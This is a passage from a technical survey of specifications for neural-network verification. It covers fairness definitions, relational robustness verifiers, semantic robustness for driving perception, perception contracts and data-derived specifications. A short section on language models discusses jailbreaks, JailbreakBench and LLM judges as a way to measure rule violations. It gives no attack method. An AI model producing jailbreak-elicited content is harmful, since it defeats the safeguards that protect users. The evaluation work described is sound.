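When checking equivalence, both networks start with the same input, so every difference comes from the weights and constants. When checking global robustness, the two networks are identical, so only the first term remains. TwoSafe, the 2026 verifier with the symmetric definition, builds on VeryDiff for this reason.

### Fairness to individuals and to groups

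Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write x for the ordinary inputs and s for the sensitive ones. A network is individually fair on a domain if

for all x, s₁ and s₂: f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂).

This is a narrow reading of "treat similar people similarly", because two people count as similar only if all their ordinary inputs are identical. Some definitions also allow the ordinary inputs to differ by up to ε. Without a confidence threshold, such a definition has the same flaw as strict global robustness. Two close applicants from one group must get the same answer as each other, because both must match a third applicant from the other group who is close to them. Walking through the domain in small steps then shows that all applicants must get the same answer.

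Demographic parity, the best-known group property, requires both groups to have the same approval rate.

The definitions diverge in this invented example. A bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. In group a, 60 applicants earn at least 40,000. In group b, 30 do, and 60 earn at least 30,000. The bank is considering two rules.

| | Approve from 40 for everyone | Approve from 40 in group a, from 30 in group b |
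|---|---|---|
| Approved in group a | 60% | 60% |
| Approved in group b | 30% | 60% |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Holds |
| Individual fairness | Holds | Fails: someone earning 35 is approved only in group b |

The income of 35 is enough to show that the second rule violates individual fairness. Parity is a probabilistic hyperproperty, so no pair of runs can refute it. If 60 applicants from group b earned at least 40 next year, the first rule would satisfy parity. A specification of parity must therefore include a distribution of applicants and, in practice, a tolerance. Even if both groups had a true approval rate of 60%, the rates in samples of 100 people from each group would typically differ by about 7 percentage points.

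*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) prefers individual fairness because group fairness captures only statistical parity and can miss unfair treatment of individuals. Individual fairness can also miss disparities between groups. The first rule formally treats every individual identically but approves half as many people from group b.

A decision is counterfactually fair in the causal sense if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group, including any effects of that change on other inputs. For example, if pay discrimination lowers every income in group b by 10, the counterpart of someone in group b who earns 35 is someone in group a who earns 45. The first rule refuses one and approves the other, so it is unfair in this sense, while the second rule is fair. The result depends entirely on the causal model, which verification can't supply.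 Counterfactual fairness is an ordinary two-run property if the model gives each applicant a single counterpart, and a probabilistic property if it gives only a distribution of possible counterparts.

Verification papers often use "counterfactual" more loosely. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) defines counterfactual unfairness as a different decision for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes. The *SMiLE* experiments also change only the recorded attribute. The first rule is counterfactually fair under this definition.

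An easy way to guarantee the strict individual property is to feed the network the same sensitive value for everybody. Conversely, any network that satisfies the property makes the same decisions as one whose sensitive input never changes. Boetius and Leue call the property overly simplistic for this reason. Leaving out sex or race is not enough for fairness in practice, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information. A proof that the property holds still rules out direct use of the recorded attribute, which is useful to know when someone else trained the network.

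### Fairness results

Networks trained in the usual way often fail even this simple test. Zhang and Sun cite work in which Biswas and Rajan checked 25 classifiers on three tasks. The verifier refuted fairness for 19, proved it for none and was inconclusive for the other 6.

Athavale and colleagues had more success with the German Credit network. They proved in about 10 seconds that gender doesn't affect its decisions at any confidence above 0.5, and got the same result for age. For the COMPAS network, which predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the verifier found a prediction with a confidence of 0.969 that changed with the defendant's recorded ethnicity. It proved fairness only above 0.999, which took almost three hours. Between 0.969 and 0.999 the answer is unknown, because the network has three outputs and the softmax approximation is too coarse. The guarantee therefore covers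 only predictions made with almost total confidence, which may be few.

Zhang and Sun start with a provably fair network, such as one that gives everybody the same answer, and change its weights only in ways that preserve fairness, aiming to avoid having to check the finished network. Their training method uses randomised response, a survey technique for protecting people's answers to sensitive questions. They report accurate models with much less computation than certified training, which runs a verifier during training. Fixing the sensitive input to a constant gives the same formal guarantee without extra computation, so the useful comparison is with a network trained that way.

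### Larger networks and smaller domains

TwoSafe represents each set of possible values as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a list of directions in which a point may move by limited amounts. It keeps one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between the runs. The third stays small when the inputs are close, even if the first two are large. Athavale and colleagues report that TwoSafe handles layers of 500 ReLUs, networks with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. They compare this with 15 ReLUs for the earlier approach, although the 2024 paper describes networks of up to 50 neurons. The tests include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. The researchers also checked the core of the soundness proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

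Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, check the bounded-change property on still larger networks, one output at a time. Their tool, SABRE, first runs RaVeN, an existing verifier that approximates the differences between the two runs. If the approximation is too coarse, SABRE picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, according to which run gives that neuron the larger input. Each case allows a tighter approximation, and SABRE keeps splitting until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. Older methods split on whether a neuron is on or off in a single run.

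The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more each kind of splitting added. The last column uses the better of two methods that split on single runs.

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by single-run splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
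| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Splitting on differences clearly helped on four of the five sets. On CIFAR-10 it solved fewer problems for the smallest perturbations (5 against 16) and more for the largest (8 against 4). Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the many CIFAR-10 neurons that could be either on or off.

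For the image networks, "global" robustness covers only inputs within a box around one seed image, and even the largest box allows each pixel to change by only 12/256 of the brightness range. The proofs compare all close pairs of inputs inside that box, which is more than local robustness does. Only the ACAS Xu problems use domains taken from the aircraft's operating conditions. The neuron counts are therefore not comparable with those of a method that covers every possible input.

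Another option is to choose a kind of network that is easier to analyse. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, replace neurons with logic gates that each combine two bits using an operation selected during training. The two copies of the network then become a Boolean formula, and a standard solver decides whether any assignment describes a violating pair. Confidence is the winning class's share of the output bits that are on, so 12 bits for one class and 8 for the other give 0.6. This isn't a softmax probability, so confidence thresholds aren't comparable with those for softmax networks.

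The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. For each network, Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest confidence at which gender or ethnicity no longer affected the answer. Every search finished within eight hours except those on German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. They also confirmed that at least one input reached each threshold, so these proofs aren't vacuous. However, numerical inputs have to be sorted into at most 20 ranges, and the proof treats all values within a range as the same.

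### Enforcing a property during training

*SMiLE* changes the architecture so that most of the network can be left out of the proof. A large network computes a set of features. Two much simpler networks compute a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and the system clips the features to those limits. A linear function turns the clipped features into the output. If the property holds for all feature values within the limits, it holds for the whole network. During training, a solver looks for a violating pair, and the training program adjusts the weights to remove it. Training succeeds when the solver proves that none remain.

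Francobaldi and colleagues report that every model in their experiments reached this point. In the monotonicity tests, they forced networks to be monotone while fitting curves of the form x + α·sin(ωx), which go up and down, so the networks had to smooth out the dips. This helps if the dips are noise, but if they are real, monotonicity is the wrong property to require.

The robustness task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is a zero. The network has one output, the logit, whose sign gives the answer. If the logit can't change by more than a fixed amount between close images, that amount again serves as a confidence threshold, and any answer whose logit is further from zero is safe. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, 97.6% of 1,000 test images were both classified correctly and proved safe, falling to 90.6% with changes of up to 0.1. The second figure is weak because about nine in ten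 digits are not zeros, so a network that always answered "not zero" would score around 90% with perfect robustness. CROWN-IBP, a specialised training method, reached 99.0% with changes of up to 0.1, but it enforces robustness only around the training images and took 11.2 seconds to classify and check the test images, compared with 0.03 seconds for *SMiLE*.

The fairness property limited how far the output could move when the protected attribute, race, changed. The models were more accurate than those from CertiFair, an earlier method, and generally varied less with race on the test data. But the limits were generous, ranging from 1 to 5 on the logit scale for the law school data. The solver would still report zero violations if a change of race alone moved a predicted probability of admission from 38% to 62% under a limit of 1, or from 8% to 92% under a limit of 5.

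## Meaningful changes to the input and requirements on the whole system

Two-run properties suit loan applications because each input is a named quantity. For camera images, the changes that matter happen in the scene. If a car is parked half a metre further left, thousands of pixels change, some from almost black to almost white, so the new image is far outside any small epsilon-ball around the old one. Also, most images inside the ball differ from the original by noise that no change to the scene would produce.

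### Similar scenes and similar outputs

Seshia and colleagues propose to define robustness on a semantic feature space, whose elements describe a scene in meaningful terms, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A renderer R turns a description s into the raw input R(s). The network f is semantically robust if

for all s, s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

This formula has the two-run form again, with rendered inputs. Seshia and colleagues deliberately leave both "≈" signs undefined because they think researchers still know too little about semantic feature spaces and rendering. Anyone who applies the formula has to decide, for example, whether moving a car by a metre is a smaller change than painting it red.

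The formula can also have the same flaw as strict global robustness. If a car drives away in steps of 10 centimetres until it is out of sight, a classifier that must assign similar scenes the same label has to label the empty road "car" too. The formula works better for an output that can change gradually, such as an estimated distance.

Dimming a light shows how robustness to meaningful changes differs from robustness in a norm. For the example network from the earlier sections, let the renderer produce R(s) = (s, 0.5s) at brightness s, so that full brightness gives the usual reference input, (1, 0.5). The margin of class A is 2.5s − 1.5, which is at least 0.25 for every brightness from 0.7 to 1, so dimming by up to 30% never changes the class. Dimming to s = 0.7 lowers the first input by 0.3. The network is not robust to L-infinity changes of that size, because it assigns (0.7, 0.2) to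 class B, but dimming cannot produce that input.

### Three ways to define the allowed changes

The simplest renderer is an explicit transformation of an existing image, such as the brightness changes and occlusions in DeepXplore. Brightness changes are easy to encode for a verifier. For a fixed image x, the product γ·x is linear in γ, so adding one layer in front of the network gives an ordinary property with γ as its only input. Rotation also has a single parameter, but each pixel of the rotated image depends on the angle through sines, cosines and interpolation between neighbouring pixels, which a verifier for piecewise linear networks has to approximate. Explicit transformations define precisely which images they allow, but they can't show the far side of a car, and moving the car leaves a hole in the background that has to be filled.

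A simulator can produce those images, because it contains a model of the whole scene. A program in Scenic, a language that Fremont and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes a family of scenes by listing the objects, the distributions of their positions and other attributes, and the conditions that every scene must meet. The renderer is usually a game engine, whose code is far too complicated for a network verifier, so in practice people sample scenes and test the network on them instead of attempting a proof. A violation found this way may be an artefact of unrealistic graphics.

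The third option is to train a generative model on real images and put it into the specification:

for all z in Z: f(G(x, z)) = f(x)

Here G is the trained generator, and the latent variables z control a change such as the amount of fog. Since G is a network, a verifier can treat G followed by f as one larger network, without anyone having to write a formula for fog.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers learned models of natural variation and the certification of robustness to real-world shifts. Certification is difficult partly because generators often keep brightness between 0 and 1 with S-shaped activation functions, which have no straight pieces. The certification method starts with a rough approximation of these functions and refines it when a counterexample turns out to be spurious.

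*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies the idea to a whole control loop. A learned surrogate replaces the camera and produces observations from the system's state and latent variables. The verifier bounds the observations that latent variables in the set Z can produce, then the controller's possible actions, then the next states. It divides the starting states into cells, and it both tries to prove each cell safe and searches it for failures.

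The weakness of this approach is that the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may differ from those the camera will record. In the dimming example, suppose a generator has learned the rule (z, 0.5z), but the real second sensor loses sensitivity in the dark and gives 0.5z². At z = 0.7 the real input is (0.7, 0.245), which the network classifies as B with a margin of −0.065. The proof is correct for the generator but doesn't hold for the real system, because the generator's value for the second input is off by about 0.1.

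One remedy is to verify a small ball around every generated input. The smallest margin in the dimming example is 0.25, and an L-infinity error of ε lowers it by at most 4ε, so the proof holds for any generator error below 0.0625. But someone must then show that real images always differ from generated ones by less than that, and measurements on finitely many images can't establish it. A generator can also produce images that no camera would record, and the verifier may then reject a good network.

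### Distributional assumptions

Many theoretical guarantees for machine learning assume that the inputs a deployed model receives come from the same distribution as its training data. Seshia and colleagues count such assumptions as specifications, and argue that they must be written in a probabilistic language. A range for each variable can express that fog is possible, but not that it is rare or that it usually comes with poor light. A probabilistic program can express both. It might draw the weather at random, then draw a visibility that depends on the weather, and then place the cars. Each run produces one scene, and the program defines a distribution over scenes.

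With a distribution D over scenes, a requirement can limit how often the network fails:

Pr[f(R(s)) is wrong, for s drawn from D] ≤ δ

The choice of the input distribution D can decide whether the requirement holds. Suppose a network misses 2% of cars in clear weather and 30% in fog, and the limit is 5% overall. If 5% of scenes are foggy, it misses 3.4% of cars and meets the limit. If 40% are foggy, it misses 13.2% and fails. A proof based on one city's weather may therefore not apply in a foggier city.

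Photographs have to be labelled by hand, but a simulator's scene description records where the cars are, so a checker can use it to get the correct answer for every rendered image.

The assumption itself also needs checking after deployment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses an interval Markov model, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another as a range. It combines verification of the model with validation in the environment where the system will operate. This gives a nested guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure and also accounts for uncertainty about whether the model fits that environment.

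### The braking requirement

For the automatic emergency braking system introduced at the beginning, the scene description also makes it possible to test whether a perception error endangers the car. Seshia and colleagues write the requirement as

always: if the car is moving, then its distance to every object is greater than Δ.

They use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. The formula doesn't refer to the network or its images. STL gives each run a verdict and a score. For "the distance is always greater than Δ", the score is the smallest value of distance minus Δ during the run. If the distance goes from 40 to 22, 9 and 3 metres and Δ is 5 metres, the score is −2. A negative score means a violation, so a falsifier can search for violations by minimising the score.

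Even this simple formula involves choices. With Δ = 5 metres, a car creeping forward in a traffic queue violates it, and a car that never moves satisfies it. Another driver can cause a violation by cutting in sharply, whatever the car does, so the environment model has to limit how other drivers behave.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

Even one camera image of 1,000 × 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid searching that space directly:

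1. They simulate the car with a perfect classifier and record the starting conditions from which it stays safe.
2. They repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. They keep the conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. This is the "region of uncertainty", where the classifier's errors could matter.
4. They generate images for that region and look for misclassifications.
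5. They simulate the whole system with the misclassified images to see whether it violates the requirement.

The first two steps need no images, but they assume that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst possible, which may not be true. A detector that alternates between "car" and "no car" could make a controller brake and accelerate repeatedly, causing a failure that a constant error would not. In that case the region of uncertainty would be too small.

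In the first case study, the car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, so the camera's classifier matters only beyond that. The images show a car on a desert road, and three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's sideways position, its distance and the image's brightness. Dreossi and colleagues sampled 1,000 combinations of these numbers for each of two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained few of them.

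Here the requirement is only that the car never reaches the obstacle, so the score is the smallest distance during the run. A negative score means that the simulated car went past the obstacle. These are the results for AlexNet:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |
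| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |

In the first three runs, AlexNet's mistake leads to a collision. In two of them, the collision depended on where the other car was in the image. When Dreossi and colleagues moved it to one side, where AlexNet recognises it, the scores rose to 9.09 for the run from 45 metres and 12.41 for the run from 56 metres. The other three rows are harmless cases. The outcome can also change abruptly. At 25 mph the car stops with more than 7 metres to spare from 45 metres but crashes from 40, so a tester who had tried only the safe cases would have had little warning.

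Inception-v3 made a more clearly harmless error. It missed a car 4.88 metres away, but the radar handles everything within 30 metres, so the outcome was the same as with a perfect classifier. This misclassification doesn't violate the system requirement, although any test of the classifier alone would count it as a failure.

The classifier may not be at fault for every collision. A car braking hard on a dry road can stop from 25 mph in about 10 metres, so a better controller might have avoided the obstacle once the radar detected it at 30 metres. Both networks also learned from photographs, so they may have missed some cars because the generated images looked artificial.

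A second study used a driving simulator and a network that detects cows. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images, but the search found a cluster of cow positions, rotations and colours that the network misclassified. When Dreossi and colleagues tried misclassified images in the simulator, most led to a collision.

Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, tried to repair the cow detector by adding misclassified images to its training data. The retrained networks were about 92% accurate on the validation set, but the car still hit the obstacle in the difficult configurations, though it braked earlier and was moving more slowly on impact. A requirement that only forbids collisions doesn't distinguish a slower collision from a faster one, although the difference could matter a great deal to the passengers.

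Seshia, Jha and Dreossi also argue that engineers with limited computing power should concentrate on errors that can cause system failures, and that robustness to every small pixel change isn't always necessary. They accept that arbitrary pixel changes still deserve attention where someone might attack the system. For accidental errors, their argument is persuasive as long as nobody reuses the network elsewhere without checking it again. Missing a car 60 metres away may be harmless at 25 mph but can be dangerous at 70 mph, when even hard braking takes about 70 metres.

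### From a system requirement to a contract for the network

The region of uncertainty shows where to look for dangerous errors, but Seshia and colleagues point out that it is not a specification for the network. Requiring correct answers throughout the region would be stricter than necessary, since missing a car in a single video frame rarely causes a crash. Engineers need a weaker condition that still keeps the car safe and that a real network can meet.

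Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate the weakest such condition automatically. They leave out the network and the camera, and model the controller and the vehicle as finite-state systems. Their algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of network outputs that could lead there. A perception system guarantees the vehicle's safety if and only if it never produces any of those sequences.

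The case study is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. In a much simpler version, the aircraft can be on the left, in the centre or on the right. The controller steers right when the network reports "left", steers left when it reports "right", and keeps straight on otherwise. Each turn moves the aircraft by one position, so it leaves the taxiway only if it steers left from the left position or right from the right position. The weakest assumption therefore rules out only two of the nine combinations of true and reported position ("right" when the aircraft is on the left, and "left" when it is on the right) and allows all other mistakes.

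Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Instead, they monitor the network against the assumption during operation, and derive smaller conditions from it for training and testing.

The aircraft needs the network because its true position is unknown, so a monitor has to rely on the reported positions. This can make the assumption stricter but never looser. If the aircraft in the simple example starts in the centre, the monitor can calculate its position from the reports so far. The first "right" moves the aircraft to the left, so the monitor rejects a second "right" immediately afterwards. If the starting position is unknown, a turn in either direction could be fatal, so the monitor can only ever accept "centre". Păsăreanu and colleagues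 therefore also estimate how often the network would violate the monitor's conditions, to find out how restrictive the monitor would be in practice.

A different approach is the perception contract, which limits how wrong an estimate may be in each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M from each true state to a set of permitted estimates, with two conditions:

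- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate is in the permitted set.
- Correctness: as long as the estimates are in the permitted sets, the controller keeps the system within a set of safe states.

Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop and brakes when the estimated distance to an obstacle is 25 metres or less. If we ignore delays, the contract "the estimate is at most 1.25 times the true distance" is enough to prevent a collision, because the estimate is at most 25 metres when the true distance reaches 20. Underestimates cause unnecessary braking but no collision, so the contract can allow them.

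Correctness is a property of the controller and the vehicle, and engineers can prove it with established methods. Conformance brings back the original difficulty because it covers every image that the camera could record in a given state. Work on perception contracts generally checks conformance only on data, so the correctness proof is rigorous but depends on an assumption supported by tests.

The two conditions can also conflict, since a wider contract is easier for the network to meet but harder for the controller to handle. If the network in the example overestimates distances by 40% in heavy rain, no contract for this controller can meet both conditions in that weather. Engineers then have to change the controller or exclude heavy rain. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that refines contracts using data and the safety requirement. When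 applied to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, it found environmental conditions under which the system might be unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. A list of such conditions is useful even if the contract is only approximate.

During operation, the system has the estimate and must work out which true states are possible, so it uses the contract in reverse. With the contract above, an estimate of 30 metres means the true distance is at least 24. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a model to give the possible error for each estimate, so that the controller can allow for it. Miao and colleagues train a Bayesian neural network, which estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, to produce the set of possible states. The controller bases its action on the riskiest state in the set.

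Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather and selected 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe. The correction made 33 of them (73%) safe and increased task completion time by an average of 2.8% in the corrected scenarios. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that didn't contain the true state, which violates conformance, a condition they could only test.

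*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* concludes that contracts for learned components do not yet offer a complete or straightforward solution. A probabilistic contract also has to account for failures that happen together. A camera and a radar that each miss an obstacle 1% of the time will both miss it 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 1% of the time if the same spray of water blinds both. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) states that a single failure rate for the network is sufficient if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, the specification has to refer to individual inputs.

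### Networks with memory and learned policies

Temporal requirements can also apply directly to a network. A recurrent network keeps an internal state that it updates with each new input, so Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying it with temporal logic, like any other state machine. For a requirement that covers ten steps, a verifier can join ten copies of the network, each passing its state to the next. The joined copies form an ordinary feedforward network, but the verification result applies only to those ten steps.

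Proving a requirement with no time limit requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no allowed input can break. Suppose a network's state h starts at 0 and changes to relu(0.5h + x) at each step, with inputs x between 0 and 1. Joining ten copies of the network, one per step, shows that h stays below 2 for ten steps. The invariant "h is between 0 and 2" extends this bound to runs of any length, because if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Finding an invariant for a large network is much harder than checking one.

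Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards allow trade-offs that a temporal requirement forbids. If a driving policy earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 per collision, an extra collision increases its total reward when it lets the car travel more than 100 extra metres. The temporal requirement "never collide" rules this out, which is one reason some researchers state the goals of reinforcement learning in temporal logic. A policy trained towards such a goal still needs verification, because training may not achieve it.

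### Text and language models

Words aren't quantities, so a norm can't directly limit how much a sentence changes. The usual alternative is to list permitted substitutes for each word and require that no combination of them changes the answer. A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to test one by one. The substitutes also have to preserve the meaning in context. "Pale" can replace "light" in a description of a colour but not in "a light comedy". Limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, since deleting the single word "not" can reverse the correct answer.

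Language networks turn each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a verifier can check regions of those vectors. But most points in such a region don't correspond to any word. Suppose the example network classifies single words, with "good" at (1, 0.5) and two permitted substitutes at (1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.5). The network assigns all three to class A. The smallest box around them also contains (0.6, 0.2), which the network assigns to class B, so a verifier that uses the box will report a counterexample that isn't a word. The triangle with the three words as its corners is a better region because it excludes that point. The network assigns class A throughout the triangle, with a margin of at least 0.1.

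A small region, by contrast, can leave out the substitutes. The network is robust around "good" within an L-infinity distance of 0.2, but neither substitute is that close. If no other word is either, the proof covers only "good". A proof for a region is therefore most useful if the region contains every permitted substitution, and anyone who reports a proof should say how many real sentences it covers.

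Language models that write text add another difficulty, because they usually choose their words at random from a distribution, and the same prompt can produce different responses. A specification can allow for this with a probability:

for every prompt p in P: Pr[the response to p violates the rule] ≤ δ

This property limits the probability of a forbidden response to δ for every prompt, including the worst one. Averaging over a distribution of prompts gives a weaker property, which can hold even if a few prompts always produce a forbidden response. The choice of δ also has to reflect how many times a user can submit a prompt. If a prompt produces a forbidden response with probability 0.1%, a user who submits it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

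Sampling responses can provide evidence about a model's behavior on one prompt, but there are far too many prompts to sample thoroughly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. Attackers search the possible prompts for jailbreaks, which make a model produce content it should refuse to write.

The specification also needs a way to decide whether a response violates the rule. JailbreakBench, a test suite that Robey describes, contains 100 kinds of undesirable behaviour in ten categories and uses another language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Robey also compares six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses, counting both false alarms and missed violations. Both kinds of error affect the measured violation rate. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a model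 that never breaks the rule will appear to break it 5% of the time, and will fail any specification that allows a rate of less than 5%.

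## Specifications derived from data, network internals or reference programs

Experts can rarely write down rules for image classifiers, so engineers usually take the specification from the labelled data. They choose a radius ε and require classification robustness, meaning that every input within ε of an example gets that example's label. Ten thousand labelled images give ten thousand such properties with almost no extra work. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification" and argue that it overfits because it covers only the neighbourhoods of labelled examples.

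### Balls that miss the test data

Geng and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between all pairs of MNIST digits with the same label. In every class, even the closest two images were clearly farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs for balls of that radius around every training image would therefore cover no new image of the same digit. A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that balls of radius 0.2 still contain no MNIST test images, and the earlier study had found three kinds of counterexample within that distance of a single image of a 1.

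This is partly due to the norm. MNIST strokes are nearly white on a black background, so shifting a stroke by one pixel changes some pixels by almost the full brightness range. An engineer could also verify a new ball around each image as it arrives, but the proof would show only that the prediction is stable, because a new image has no label.

### Balls that contain another class

Balls can also cross true class boundaries, as noted earlier for any fixed radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how easily this happens with handwritten digits. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input x* within ε of x that gets the same prediction as x but has a different true class.

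Their automated attack alters an image of a digit without using the network. It slightly rotates and shifts the training images of all other digits, picks the one closest to the original, and changes the original towards it within the allowed distance. Under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, it also splits the changes into clusters and tries to leave some out. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. People then labelled the altered images, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

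| Attack | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested the altered images on a network proved, for 87% of test images, to give the correct label to every input within 0.4 of the image. The network agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. These figures follow almost directly from the table, because where the proof holds, the network can't change its label inside the ball and so disagrees with people wherever they change theirs. The property was correctly proved, but it requires the wrong label for those images.

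A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since it lets white pixels fall to 0.6 and black ones rise to 0.4. At 0.5, every image could become uniform grey, so no network could be robust on two different digits. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii, and they expect the same problem elsewhere once networks become that robust. They also report that even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks were.

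*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how this can happen. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white ignores most small changes, so it is very robust under L-infinity. But rounding can make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. If a measure always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, we could classify every input correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

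### What epsilon-balls are still good for

Critics of epsilon-balls have made some of the best arguments for them. Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness within a norm ball a useful benchmark task, and Geng and colleagues (2024) accept that balls are a fair way to test robustness. A ball is meant to test resistance to small changes, not to cover unseen images, so a counterexample inside a small enough ball is a real fault, however few test images the ball contains.

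The second objection can also be answered, by choosing a radius too small to change the true class. But someone has to judge how small that is, and the safe radius differs from image to image. An 8 that only a faint stroke distinguishes from a 3 allows much less change than a clearly drawn 0.

### Activation patterns

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. Geng and colleagues noticed that images of the same digit tend to switch the same neurons on and off even when their pixels differ greatly. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. It takes the place of the ball as the precondition:

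for every x that follows the pattern of class c: f(x) = c.

To find the pattern for a class, a program runs all training images of that class through the network. It requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least a share δ of the images, and off if it was on for at most 1 − δ of them. With δ = 1, the pattern includes only the neurons on which all the images agree. A lower δ adds neurons and so makes the pattern stricter, although Geng and colleagues call this "relaxing" it. These are their results for the digit 1:

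| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Other test images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The share of images that follow the pattern falls well below δ because each neuron has its own 1% or 5% of exceptions, and an image has to match all the listed neurons at once.

A pattern found in this way is only a candidate until a verifier checks it. Fixing neurons makes the check easier because the verifier no longer has to consider both cases of each fixed neuron's ReLU, which is linear if the neuron must be on and zero if it must be off. A second check is that no input can follow the patterns of two classes. This is guaranteed if one pattern needs a neuron on and the other needs it off.

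The example network shows why the first check is necessary. Its hidden neurons are h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and h2 = relu(x1 − x2), and its scores are A = 2·h1 and B = h2 + 1.5. Suppose the training examples of class A are (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.9). All three switch h1 on and h2 off, so that is the pattern for any δ. Within the unit square, every point with x1 ≤ x2 except (0, 0) follows it. Score B is 1.5 throughout this triangle, but score A is 2·(x1 + x2), so A wins only where x1 + x2 is above 0.75. The point (0.2, 0.3) follows the pattern but gets class B, which refutes the candidate.

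With hundreds of neurons, patterns can be specific enough to be verified. For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that every input in the input space that follows the pattern gets class 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. That seems too generous, because many images that nobody would call a 1 probably also follow it.

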